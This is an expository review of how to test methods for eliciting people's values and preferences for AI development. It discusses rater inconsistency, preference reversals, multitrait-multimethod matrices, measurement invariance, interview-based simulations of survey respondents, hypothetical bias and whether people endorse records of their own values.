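These results come from seven pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged to be equivalent. Some of those judgments are debatable. One security question specified that the researcher would not exploit the flaws, while the other asked for "detailed steps", which a careful rater might consider riskier. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so nobody can tell how much of the 16.7% is due to wording rather than ordinary inconsistency. The average scores for the two security questions were almost the same (48 and 49), so the wording didn't raise or lower ratings overall. For the reactor prompts, the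 average fell from 80 to 65, which is better evidence that the wording mattered.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect a dataset's verdicts. For each person, they divided the variation in scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in scores for prompts drawn at random from all those the person had scored. They counted people with low ratios as consistent. They then drew raters five at a time and called a prompt harmful if the majority scored it above 50. When they excluded the inconsistent raters, the verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters also scored prompts about 13 points higher on average, so pooling everyone's scores would give more lenient verdicts than using the consistent raters alone.

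This result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the excluded raters were worse. The researchers removed everyone above the median, which is half of the sample. In an appendix, they report that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half remained and 11 when only the less consistent half did, so some verdicts change whichever half is removed. The ratio is also a poor measure of contradiction, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who scores every prompt about self-harm at 90 has a very low ratio, but a developer might prefer to keep a rater with a higher ratio who distinguishes a question about staying safe from a request for methods. The researchers say they don't know whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost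 none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it by recruiting people with different traits.

In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Position: Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether RLHF may be treating noise as signal. In the later version, they assert that much of current practice does. The data fit the earlier, more cautious wording better.

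### Choices, prices and ratings

People can also contradict themselves when the format of the answer changes, even if they understand the question perfectly. The classic case is the preference reversal, in which someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Slovic's clean-air example was one of these. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, first demonstrated the effect with pairs of bets like this one:

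- The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in several such pairs. About an hour later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then set a higher price on the long shot. Of the students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. When students chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time.

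Random errors cannot explain such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each person has one true preference and makes occasional errors in both tasks. In the best-fitting version, the two kinds of reversal were equally common, whereas in the first experiment one was about 14 times as common as the other. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either, because students who reversed reported preferences just as strong as those of students who didn't.

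The researchers attribute the reversals to people using different procedures for pricing and choosing. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. When they choose, they can compare the two bets feature by feature, and they give more weight to the odds. Reversals were less frequent when another group of students stated the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. Reversals still occurred when 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions.

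One of these students chose the safe bet all three times he saw the pair. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded that he also priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550. Retesting him with only one method would not have revealed the problem, because his choices consistently favored the safe bet and his prices consistently favored the long shot.

The experimenters interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed and urged them to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after learning that someone could exploit their answers to take points from them repeatedly. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt. Economists have reproduced the reversals many times since. Although these experiments tested bets rather than values, a developer who learns people's priorities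 from a single format runs the same risk of recording what the format emphasises.

Feedback on language models has a similar problem. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of individual replies on a scale of 1 to 7 and, separately, judgments of which of two replies was better or whether they were equal. When they converted the ratings into rankings, these disagreed with the direct judgments in 58% of 500 comparisons. Random answers would disagree 67% of the time if a tie and a win for either reply were equally likely. But someone who gave both replies a 7 and then chose one counted as inconsistent, even though she might have had a slight preference that the scale was too coarse to record. Disagreements were more common when people saw the replies as close in quality. Some disagreements seem to reflect different standards, because in some cases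 people rated dense replies higher but favoured accuracy when comparing replies.

The format also affected which AI system appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on rankings and another on ratings, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several replies by a language model. When people ranked the results, the system trained on rankings improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the results instead, the system trained on rankings improved by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5. A developer who trains and evaluates a system with the same format could therefore overestimate how much people like it.

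An older dispute was about survey questions that leave out an answer people want to give. The Moral Machine was an online survey about self-driving cars with failed brakes, in which people had to choose which of two groups would die. Keswani and colleagues note that researchers have since used its data as a benchmark for voting algorithms and language models. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the survey forced people to treat some lives as worth more than others. When they added the option of treating both groups equally, most people chose it when the groups differed in characteristics such as gender. The Moral Machine researchers defended their method in a published reply.

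Both formats can be useful. A forced choice shows which way people lean when equal treatment is impossible, while the extra option shows whether they want the car to consider such characteristics at all. Someone who had only the forced-choice answers could design a car that discriminates, even though most respondents object to discrimination.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A correlation between two methods is hard to interpret on its own. If people who score high on benevolence in a questionnaire also score high on it in an interview, both methods may be measuring benevolence or a desire to make a good impression. Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two attributes by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, which they call a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

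The figures below come from an invented example in which 200 people fill in a values questionnaire and choose between actions in a series of everyday dilemmas. Each method scores every person on benevolence (caring for the people close to them) and on achievement (personal success). The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations across the 200 people.

| | Benevolence, questionnaire | Achievement, questionnaire | Benevolence, dilemmas | Achievement, dilemmas |
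|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Achievement, questionnaire | 0.25 | (0.82) | | |
| Benevolence, dilemmas | 0.55 | 0.10 | (0.78) | |
| Achievement, dilemmas | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.80) |

A tester should first check that the correlations between two measures of the same value, 0.55 for benevolence and 0.50 for achievement, are well above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between different values measured by different methods (0.10 and 0.08), which share neither value nor method, and those between different values measured by the same method (0.25 and 0.20). Campbell and Fiske add that the values should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used, but a tester needs at least three values to check this.

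Now suppose the questionnaire's benevolence and achievement scores correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.25. Its benevolence score would then be more closely related to its achievement score than to benevolence in the dilemmas (0.55), probably because some people tick "very much like me" for almost everything. A tester who calculated only the correlation between the two benevolence scores would miss this.

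Researchers often correct for such habits by subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. *AI and My Values* (2026) used this correction in a study whose participants filled in a values questionnaire and also chatted with a language model. After the correction, a higher rating on one value lowers a person's scores on the others, which lowers the correlations between different values and makes the matrix test easier to pass.

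Real matrices often fail to show that measures are valid. In one that Campbell and Fiske reprint, researchers used an interview and a checklist to measure 57 people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers. In the interview, attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a general attitude to authority. On the checklist, the same correlation was only 0.23. The two methods agreed moderately about fathers (0.40) and hardly at all about bosses (−0.10). In the studies they reviewed, Campbell and Fiske found that the method often influenced results more than the attribute being measured did. They thought most psychologists would be surprised by how poor the evidence of validity was.

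Statisticians have since developed models that separate the effects of attribute and method, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* points out that these models often fail to produce a solution and that experts disagree about how to specify them. It proposes keeping Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but applying them to correlations from which a statistical model has removed random error. Either way, the matrix evaluates a method across a group of people and can't show whether any one person's record is right.

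### Questionnaires and what people choose

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of data such a matrix needs in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. The participants filled in a 40-item questionnaire about ten basic values, then worked through well over 100 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. In one, a parent learns that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house, although the two had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Each option represents a different value, and a participant's score for a value depends on how often they chose its options.

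Questionnaire scores and dilemma choices correlated at 0.41, which Huang and colleagues describe as a gap between knowledge and action. But they calculated this figure from the group's average score on each of the ten values, without comparing each person's questionnaire with their own choices. With only ten values, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in four if the two sets of averages were unrelated.

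Group averages can also disagree even when every individual is consistent. Suppose the people who care most about tradition choose the traditional option more often than anyone else. The group might still rarely choose it, because reminding a former partner of family traditions is usually bad advice. To find out whether the methods agree about individuals, a researcher would have to correlate the two tradition scores across the 47 people, do the same for the other nine values, and compare the results with the correlations between different values. Huang and colleagues have published their raw results, so others could attempt this.

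Even then, two limitations would remain. When a dilemma appeared twice in the session, participants chose the same option only 69.4% of the time. This is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four options, but such noise weakens any correlation with the questionnaire. Participants also chose between written responses to other people's problems, rather than acting on anything themselves. A low correlation would therefore show that two kinds of self-report disagree, but not that people fail to live by their values.

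Keswani and colleagues compared each participant's own account of their kidney decisions with the weights that a statistical model had learned from that participant's choices. They asked the participants who completed all five sessions how strongly each of eight features had influenced their decisions, on a seven-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor of". The participants also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers report the differences as distances between two sets of weights, which don't translate simply into percentages.

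The researchers suggest that the gap between scores and weights was largest for the most stable participants because these people relied on very few features but said several others mattered too. The participants may have overestimated how many features they considered, or they may have had real concerns that rarely decided a case. For example, a participant might look at past crimes only when two patients have the same number of dependents. Crimes matter to her, but a model trained on random pairs will give them almost no weight.

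The rating scale could also have produced some of this gap. Someone who gives her main feature the maximum score of 3 and the other seven a score of 1 has assigned it only 30% of the total, even if it decides nearly all of her choices. People with simple rules will therefore seem to misreport their weights more than people who balance many features. The rankings don't have this problem, and the four groups of participants did not differ significantly on either the rankings or the written descriptions.

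### When agreement misleads and disagreement is harmless

Two methods can agree because they share the same error. Campbell and Fiske show that when methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise, including those between different attributes. This is a particular risk when one language model both interviews people and scores the results. Suppose a developer has a model interview a participant about her values and then infer them from her chat logs. If the model tends to describe everyone as valuing independence, the two profiles will match regardless of what she said.

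The developer can check for this by comparing each person's interview profile with both her own chat profile and other people's. If her interview matches a stranger's chats almost as well as her own, most of the agreement comes from the model. Using a second model as the scorer helps only if the two models have different tendencies. When Huang and colleagues gave their dilemmas to ten models from American and Chinese companies, every pair's choices correlated at 0.99 or higher. Models that make such similar choices may well share biases when they score people too, so a human scorer or a conventional questionnaire would be a more independent check.

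Two methods may also disagree because they measure different things, even if neither has failed. One may record who a participant thinks should get a kidney, and the other who she would choose. A questionnaire may record how important honesty is to a person in general, while a dilemma records whether honesty outweighs kindness in one situation. But a developer could excuse any bad result by claiming that the methods measure different things, so the tester should write down beforehand which measures ought to agree, and roughly how closely.

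### Whether a word means the same to everyone

Answers can pass all of these comparisons even when people understand a question differently. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will probably each read "assists the user effectively" the same way they read "helpful", so rewording the question won't expose the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that none of their consistency checks can detect it.

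A question has measurement invariance if people who hold the same view give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a developer can't tell whether two groups have different values or merely use a word differently.

Suppose a user has lost his job. One reply lists the benefits he can claim, and another offers sympathy. Older raters give the first reply 80 out of 100 for helpfulness and the second 40, while younger raters give them 50 and 75. The younger raters may care more about emotional support. Or the two groups may both think the man needs the list more, but the younger raters use "helpful" for replies that make people feel better. To find out, the developer could ask everyone how informative and how supportive each reply is, and which one the man should receive. If the groups agree on all of these questions and differ only on "helpful", they are using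 the word differently.

Psychologists have a more general version of this check, called differential item functioning analysis. They match people from different groups who gave similar answers to a set of related questions, then test whether the groups still differ on the question being checked. The method depends on the related questions meaning the same thing across groups, so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpreted the criteria. If the interpretations differ, they suggest replacing the question of whether a reply is "helpful" with narrower ones, such as whether it is accurate, complete and clearly written.

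A test of invariance only covers the groups that took part. The raters in *PluriHarms* all lived in the United States and scored prompts in English. A developer could use their scores to check whether American men and women understand "harmful" the same way, but would need new data to learn whether a translation of the word means the same thing to people in Brazil or Japan.

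## Predicting later judgments and choices

A record of someone's values is of little use to a developer unless it applies to new cases. An AI system that helps allocate kidneys will meet patients who didn't appear in any survey, and a chatbot will receive requests that nobody has rated. Testers can simulate new cases by hiding some of a person's answers, predicting them from the rest, and counting how often the predictions are right.

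In the kidney survey, a tester could use 50 of a participant's 60 choices to estimate how much weight she gives to each feature, then predict the other 10. Those 10 pairs have to be new, because predicting a repeated pair mostly measures stability. The tester could also ask a different kind of question, such as whether a health district should fund one large hospital or three small ones. If her kidney choices came from a general standard, such as doing the most good with a scarce resource, a record of that standard should help predict her answer, but a list of weights for waiting time and dependents would not.

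### What to predict

Answers a person gives in the same sitting as the elicitation are the easiest to predict, because her mood hasn't changed, the questions look alike, and she remembers what she has just said. Answers from a later session are harder to predict, because some of what influenced her the first time has gone. Choices with money at stake are harder still, because acting on her values now costs her money. Behaviour in ordinary life is the hardest to predict, because habits, other people and lack of time all affect it, and she may not notice that one of her values is relevant.

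### Five-minute interviews

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues used the easiest target. The paper introduced GATE (generative active task elicitation), an early method in which a language model interviews people about their preferences. They recruited 388 people and asked each about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants for five minutes. Depending on the version, it invented borderline cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Others wrote a short description of their preferences, and some of the people asked about articles labelled examples instead.

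Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read each person's transcript or description and estimated the probability that they would answer yes to each case. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers preferred this to counting correct guesses because nobody can always guess a person's answer. But the score favours overconfidence. If a person has a 60% chance of saying yes, a model scores 0.52 on average by estimating 60% and 0.60 by estimating 100%.

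Predictions based on the interviews were better than predictions made with no information about the person, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only for the version with borderline cases. The interviews beat the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the researchers also counted how quickly each method gathered useful information. On stealing bread, the only moral subject, the interviews' advantage over written descriptions was not statistically significant, but with 20 to 30 people per method, the study could have missed a modest difference.

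The interview may also have produced some of the agreement. A participant who has just told GPT-4 that stealing bread to survive isn't immoral may feel obliged to say the same a minute later. Li and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing how often interviewed and uninterviewed participants said yes to each case, and found none. But the uninterviewed participants had just written down their views, so they may have felt the same obligation. A second session some days later would have been a better check. It would also have shown how often people repeat their own judgments, which we would need to know to tell how many of the wrong predictions were avoidable.

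Even this easy test can expose a bad record. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". The participant was sincere, but the rule was incomplete because they hadn't thought of universities. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information at all.

### Two-hour interviews

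*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test. The figures here come from the study's November 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking first for their life stories, then about work, money, health, religion and politics, and finally about what they valued most. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test, and played five games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

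The researchers then gave Claude a participant's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to answer as that person would. They call the result a simulation. For comparison, they built some simulations from demographic details alone and others from a participant's short, one-paragraph self-description. They left the question being predicted out of the input so that a simulation couldn't copy the answer. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

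The simulations matched 60.4% of people's answers with demographics alone, 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the other survey answers, and 72.8% with both the interview and the other survey answers. The participants matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers when they answered the same questions again two weeks later.

These figures compare the simulations with answers from the same round as the interview, so they show little about how accurate a record remains over time. The researchers also scored the simulations against the answers people gave two weeks later, and the ranking of the simulations didn't change.

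Some of the correct predictions did not require insight into the person. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, so long conversations were not essential either.

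The overall figure overstates how well the simulations predict values, because it combines questions about attitudes with questions about facts and behaviour. On 35 questions about facts and behaviour, simulations given both the interview and the survey answers had a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.63 for people's own repeated answers. On 30 questions about social and moral attitudes, the simulations' kappa was 0.40, compared with 0.62 for people's own answers. Simulations given only the survey answers did better on these attitudes (0.37) than those given only the interview (0.27), probably because attitudes help predict related attitudes.

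Several members of the team have a financial interest in the technology. Three co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, a fourth owns shares in it, and a fifth co-founded a similar firm. They designed the study and collected the data before founding either company, but made the revisions afterwards. They have published their code and aggregate results, and academic researchers can apply for access to the survey answers but not the interviews.

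### Scoring against a floor and a ceiling

An accuracy of 72.8% is hard to interpret without a floor, which is the accuracy a tester could achieve without information about the individual, and a ceiling, which depends on how predictable people are. If 95% of people choose the first of two options, a tester can be right 95% of the time by always guessing that option. If people contradict themselves on a third of the questions, 72.8% may be as good as anyone could expect.

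Park and colleagues report both. Random guessing would match 35% of answers, but always choosing the commonest answer in the sample would match 59.3%, so this is the better floor. The ceiling is the 79.5% of answers that people reproduced themselves. The simplest way to use it is to divide by it:

share of ceiling = accuracy / retest agreement

For the interview and survey together, this gives 72.8 / 79.5 = 92%. It sounds impressive until one does the same for demographics, which give 60.4 / 79.5 = 76%. Always choosing the commonest answer earns 75%. A better score starts from the floor:

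share of possible gain = (accuracy − floor) / (retest agreement − floor)

The interview and survey now score (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 67%, and demographics score 1.1 / 20.2 = 5%.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of ceiling | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
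| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Both calculations use the same data, but only the second shows that demographics barely predict how one person differs from the rest. Reporting only the share of the ceiling can make an almost useless method look good.

A tester should also compare an elaborate method with a simple statistical one. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. It predicted 72.6% of a person's responses from their demographics and their other survey and personality answers, almost exactly as many as the simulations that used both interviews and surveys. But the simulations work without other people's answers to the same question. When the researchers trained a language model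 on such answers as well as the interviews and surveys, accuracy rose to 75.2%.

Comparing a method with the floor helps testers avoid crediting it for predictions that only reflect what most people think. A language model may also substitute its own default answers for the person's. To check this, Park and colleagues ran simulations for 200 participants without giving the model any personal information. Simulations based on demographics matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. The richer record made the predictions more individual, which a tester couldn't tell from accuracy alone.

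### Why the ceiling is not a strict limit

A good record of a person's values can predict her answer to a question better than her own earlier answer does. If a participant departs by accident from her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, she will give the same answer on two occasions only 82% of the time. Someone who knows her usual answer will predict any single response correctly 90% of the time.

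How far prediction accuracy can exceed the retest rate depends on how inconsistency is spread across people and questions. On the 52 yes-or-no questions in Park and colleagues' study, people repeated 88.4% of their answers. If every participant were equally likely to depart from their usual answer on every question, a perfect record of their usual answers would be right about 94% of the time. But if some people had completely fixed views and the rest answered at random, as Converse supposed about voters, a perfect record would do no better than 88.4%, since random answers can't be predicted better than chance. The real limit is probably somewhere in between. The simulations with both sources reached 83.8%.

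Memory has the opposite effect, raising retest consistency above what people's opinions alone would produce. Park and colleagues compared their retest with reliability estimates from the General Social Survey's panels, whose members answered every two years. They found that their own participants were more consistent on 108 of 131 shared questions, and they suggest memory as one reason. They conclude that the retest is a demanding benchmark. This may be right, but their comparison ignores that a perfect record could exceed the retest, so 92% of the ceiling doesn't necessarily mean 92% of what is possible.

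The ceiling also differs from person to person. The simulations tended to be least accurate for groups whose members contradicted themselves most, as with the unstable participants in the kidney study. A low score for one person may therefore reflect her inconsistency, so a tester should compare it with her own retest instead of the group's.

### Correcting for unreliable answers

When answers fall on a scale, testers usually report the correlation between predictions and answers. Random error in either one lowers this correlation, even if the record behind the predictions is perfect. A standard remedy, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

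corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of answers × reliability of predictions)

On survey questions with ordered options, the answers from Park and colleagues' simulations with both sources correlated at 0.64 with people's answers. People's answers correlated at 0.76 with their own answers two weeks later, and the simulations' answers correlated at about 0.98 across two runs. Corrected for inconsistency in both sets of answers, the correlation between simulations and people is 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74.

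A perfect record would have a corrected correlation of 1. Comparing this 0.74 with the retest correlation of 0.76 would make the simulations look better than they are, because the correction has already removed the error that lowers the retest correlation. Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so the simulations account for a little over half of the lasting differences between people on a typical question of this kind.

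The correction assumes that people's errors on the two occasions are unrelated. If people repeat an answer from memory or misread the question the same way twice, the retest overstates their reliability and the correction is too small. If some of them changed their minds, the formula treats the change as error, and the correction is too large for anyone who wants to predict their current views. A tester should always report the uncorrected figure too, since the developer will have to work with the actual predictions.

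Almost all of the correction here reflects the people's inconsistency, because the simulations are far more consistent. In a group of 200 participants, simulations with both sources repeated 95% of their survey answers when run again, while the people repeated 80%. In the economic games, the figures were 87% and 53%. The simulations were therefore consistently wrong about many answers, and a developer who retested only the simulations would not learn whether they matched the people they simulated.

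### Choices with money at stake

Park and colleagues used games to test how well predictions extend from opinions to choices. In one game, participants divided money between themselves and another player. In others, they decided how much to entrust to someone who might return a share, how much to return when they were the one entrusted, how much to contribute to a common pot, and whether to cooperate with a partner. They could earn up to $10 in each round of the study.

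The researchers converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the predictions were from the real choices. Predictions from demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and predictions from the two-hour interview and the survey together were off by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the interview and survey did no better than ignoring individual differences. When people made the choices again two weeks later, their answers differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average.

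A correlation can hide this failure. Across the five games, each person's choices correlated moderately (0.45) with those of the simulation built from both sources. But most people are more generous in some games than in others, and a simulation can get a high correlation just by matching this pattern. A tester has to look at one game at a time to find out whether the simulation can identify generous people. Within a game, the average correlation was only 0.11, compared with 0.44 for people's own repeated choices. Demographics gave a correlation of 0.04, so the interviews and surveys helped a little in ranking people, but not enough to make the predictions more accurate.

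The simulations seem to have reverted to the language model's default behavior. Claude entrusted half of the money to the other player when it had no information about a person and 52% on average when it had the interview and survey, whereas real participants entrusted 68%. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. Alternatively, the interviews may have contained relevant clues that Claude failed to use. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether people who read the transcripts predict participants' choices in the games better than Claude did.

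Economists have long compared what people say they would pay for something, such as a cleaner lake, with what people pay when they really have to. People tend to state a higher amount when no payment follows, which is called hypothetical bias. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had elicited both amounts in the same way. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the actual one. A later analysis of 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, concludes that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

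These estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because a few comparisons in Murphy and colleagues' data had very high ratios. If five comparisons gave ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 10, the median would be 1.35 but the mean would be about 3. In both analyses, people typically overstate what they would pay, though not always by much.

Exaggeration of this kind doesn't necessarily spoil a record of values. If everyone doubles every amount, their priorities stay in the same order. But people may exaggerate more for causes that sound noble, such as clean air, than for goods such as a computer. A developer would then overestimate how much they are willing to give up for those causes. To detect this, a tester has to compare hypothetical and real payments for each kind of good, not just halve every amount.

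### Predicting health decisions

Some of the best evidence about ordinary behaviour comes from health research. Researchers use discrete choice experiments, which are surveys much like the kidney study, to ask people to choose between treatments or services with different features. They use the answers to predict who will accept, say, a vaccination or a cancer screening. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, found 14 studies that compared such predictions with real decisions, and combined the results of the ten that had data on individuals.

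The surveys correctly predicted 89% of the people who went on to accept but only 52% of those who declined. This overprediction of acceptance resembles hypothetical bias, since saying yes in a survey is easier than giving up an afternoon for a real appointment.

Here too, a tester needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of predicting that everyone makes the most common choice. Imagine that 200 people are offered a vaccine and half accept. The survey would correctly predict the choices of 89 of the 100 who accept and 52 of the 100 who decline. Its overall accuracy would be 70.5%, compared with 50% from predicting that everyone accepts. If 160 accept, the survey's accuracy would rise to about 82%, but predicting that everyone accepts would be right 80% of the time.

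An earlier review of six studies reported a similar figure for people who accepted (88%) but a much lower one for people who declined (34%). The newer average is more encouraging, but results still differ greatly between studies. Surveys were better at identifying people who would decline when they were conducted in clinics or analyzed with certain statistical models. ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), a professional health economics society's summary of one study, reports that such surveys can predict real choices if the analysis allows people to differ in what they want and in how consistently they choose.

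None of the 14 studies tested the trade-offs that the surveys are designed to measure. A survey might imply that people would travel an extra 30 minutes for a less painful test, but Zhang and colleagues found no study that checked such a figure against behaviour. A method could correctly predict that someone will accept a vaccine and still give a badly wrong account of their reasons. The lack of such tests is a serious gap for a developer who wants to know how many years of waiting should offset five years of life.

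### When people act against their values

A choice can be a poor guide to what someone values, though this test has so far used real choices as the standard for judging the record. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which are the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two often coincide, and there is no reason to doubt that a child who chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla prefers chocolate. But a worker who puts all of her retirement savings into her employer's shares may not know how risky that is.

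Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which people's choices are especially likely to depart from their interests. People may accept a default without really choosing, face too many complicated options, have little experience of the decision, be swayed by marketing, or have to weigh the present against the future.

Defaults can strongly affect the choices used to test an elicitation method. At four American companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up for it. After the companies began enrolling people automatically, with the option of leaving, 86% to 96% were members. A questionnaire that recorded every employee as wanting to save would match the enrolment of only a minority under the old rule but nearly everyone under the new one, even though the employees' values presumably had not changed.

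People's plans for the future can also differ from what they choose when the time comes, as Beshears and colleagues illustrate with a calculation. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. A person gives full weight to whatever happens now and half weight to everything later. If she considers doing the task next month, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the task's value to her is −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and she plans to do it. When the day comes, the effort is immediate and the value is −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so she puts it off. She may make the same plan every month and never carry it out.

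Someone may plan to do something next month and then put it off when the time comes. A survey taken beforehand will record the plan, while a tester who watches her will record the delay. Her choices alone don't establish which one reflects what she really wants. A person may also lack the option her values favour, like a nurse who cares most about evenings with her children but can only find work on the night shift. In these cases, a wrong prediction about a person's choices doesn't show that the record of her values is wrong.

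Beshears and colleagues focus on people's interests, which can differ from their values. Someone who donates a kidney to a stranger may act against her interests because of her values. But the same obstacles can keep people from acting on values that have nothing to do with self-interest. Procrastination, for example, can delay a charitable donation as easily as a pension contribution.

A defender of a failed method could abuse this argument by blaming every wrong prediction on temptation, habit or bad luck, so that no behaviour could count against a record. A value that never shows in any choice is hard to distinguish from a slogan. Suppose a man says he values honesty above everything, yet lies to his customers, his wife and the tax office whenever it suits him, and makes no effort to change. He might sincerely hold a standard he always fails to meet, but nothing he does supports this explanation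 over the simpler one that he likes how honesty sounds.

The objection only requires people's values to affect some of their choices, even if they don't always live up to them. A person who overeats may refuse to keep biscuits in the house. Someone who never gets round to saving may sign up at once when an employer requires a yes-or-no answer. Beshears and colleagues recommend looking at such active decisions, choices people make after long experience, and people's reports of their own preferences, because no single source is reliable enough.

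A tester can make prediction a fair test by deciding beforehand which choices should reflect a value and which obstacles would excuse a failed prediction. If procrastination explains why a questionnaire about saving predicts enrolment poorly, the questionnaire should predict better among employees who have to choose than among those who can put off the decision. If it doesn't, procrastination is a poor explanation. In studies of kidney allocation, most participants will never have to choose who receives an organ, so a tester can check their later judgments but not their conduct.

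A method can also predict people's choices accurately without capturing their values. A shopping app may correctly predict that a customer will order crisps tonight because she has ordered them every night this week. But she may be trying to break this habit, and she could reject a record that listed crisps among the things she values.

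## Showing people the result and asking whether they endorse it

If the customer refuses to count crisps among her values, the app's developers can't defend the result by saying they predicted her order correctly, because they set out to record her values rather than her habits. If she thinks over a recorded value and still doesn't recognise it, it is hard to say in what sense it is hers.

Endorsement has a standing that the other criteria lack. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom *AI and My Values* quotes, wants AI systems to follow principles that win "reflective endorsement" from people with different moral beliefs. Tests of elicitation methods are narrower, since each person judges only the record of her own values. The form of that record varies. In a study by Klingefjord and colleagues, participants saw short statements of values that a chatbot had drawn from their conversations. Participants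 in WeBuildAI, a project on distributing donated food, judged statistical models of their own decisions.

How much a refusal proves depends on what the developers claim the record shows. If they claim only that the customer tends to buy crisps, her objection doesn't refute them, because she does buy crisps. If they claim to know what she would accept on reflection, a considered refusal is close to decisive, though she could still be wrong about herself. A participant in the kidney survey who always marks down obese patients may sincerely deny it. People also object to wording. One participant in *AI and My Values* hesitated to say she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she thought it might make her sound like a Republican.

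Acceptance is usually weaker evidence than refusal, because people tend to accept records of their values whether or not they are accurate. Suppose 90% of people accept an accurate record and 75% accept an inaccurate one. If a tester initially thinks a record is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate, a yes raises the probability that it is accurate from 50% to only 55% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75)), while a no lowers it to 29% (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25)). A tester therefore can't interpret a yes without knowing how often people accept inaccurate records.

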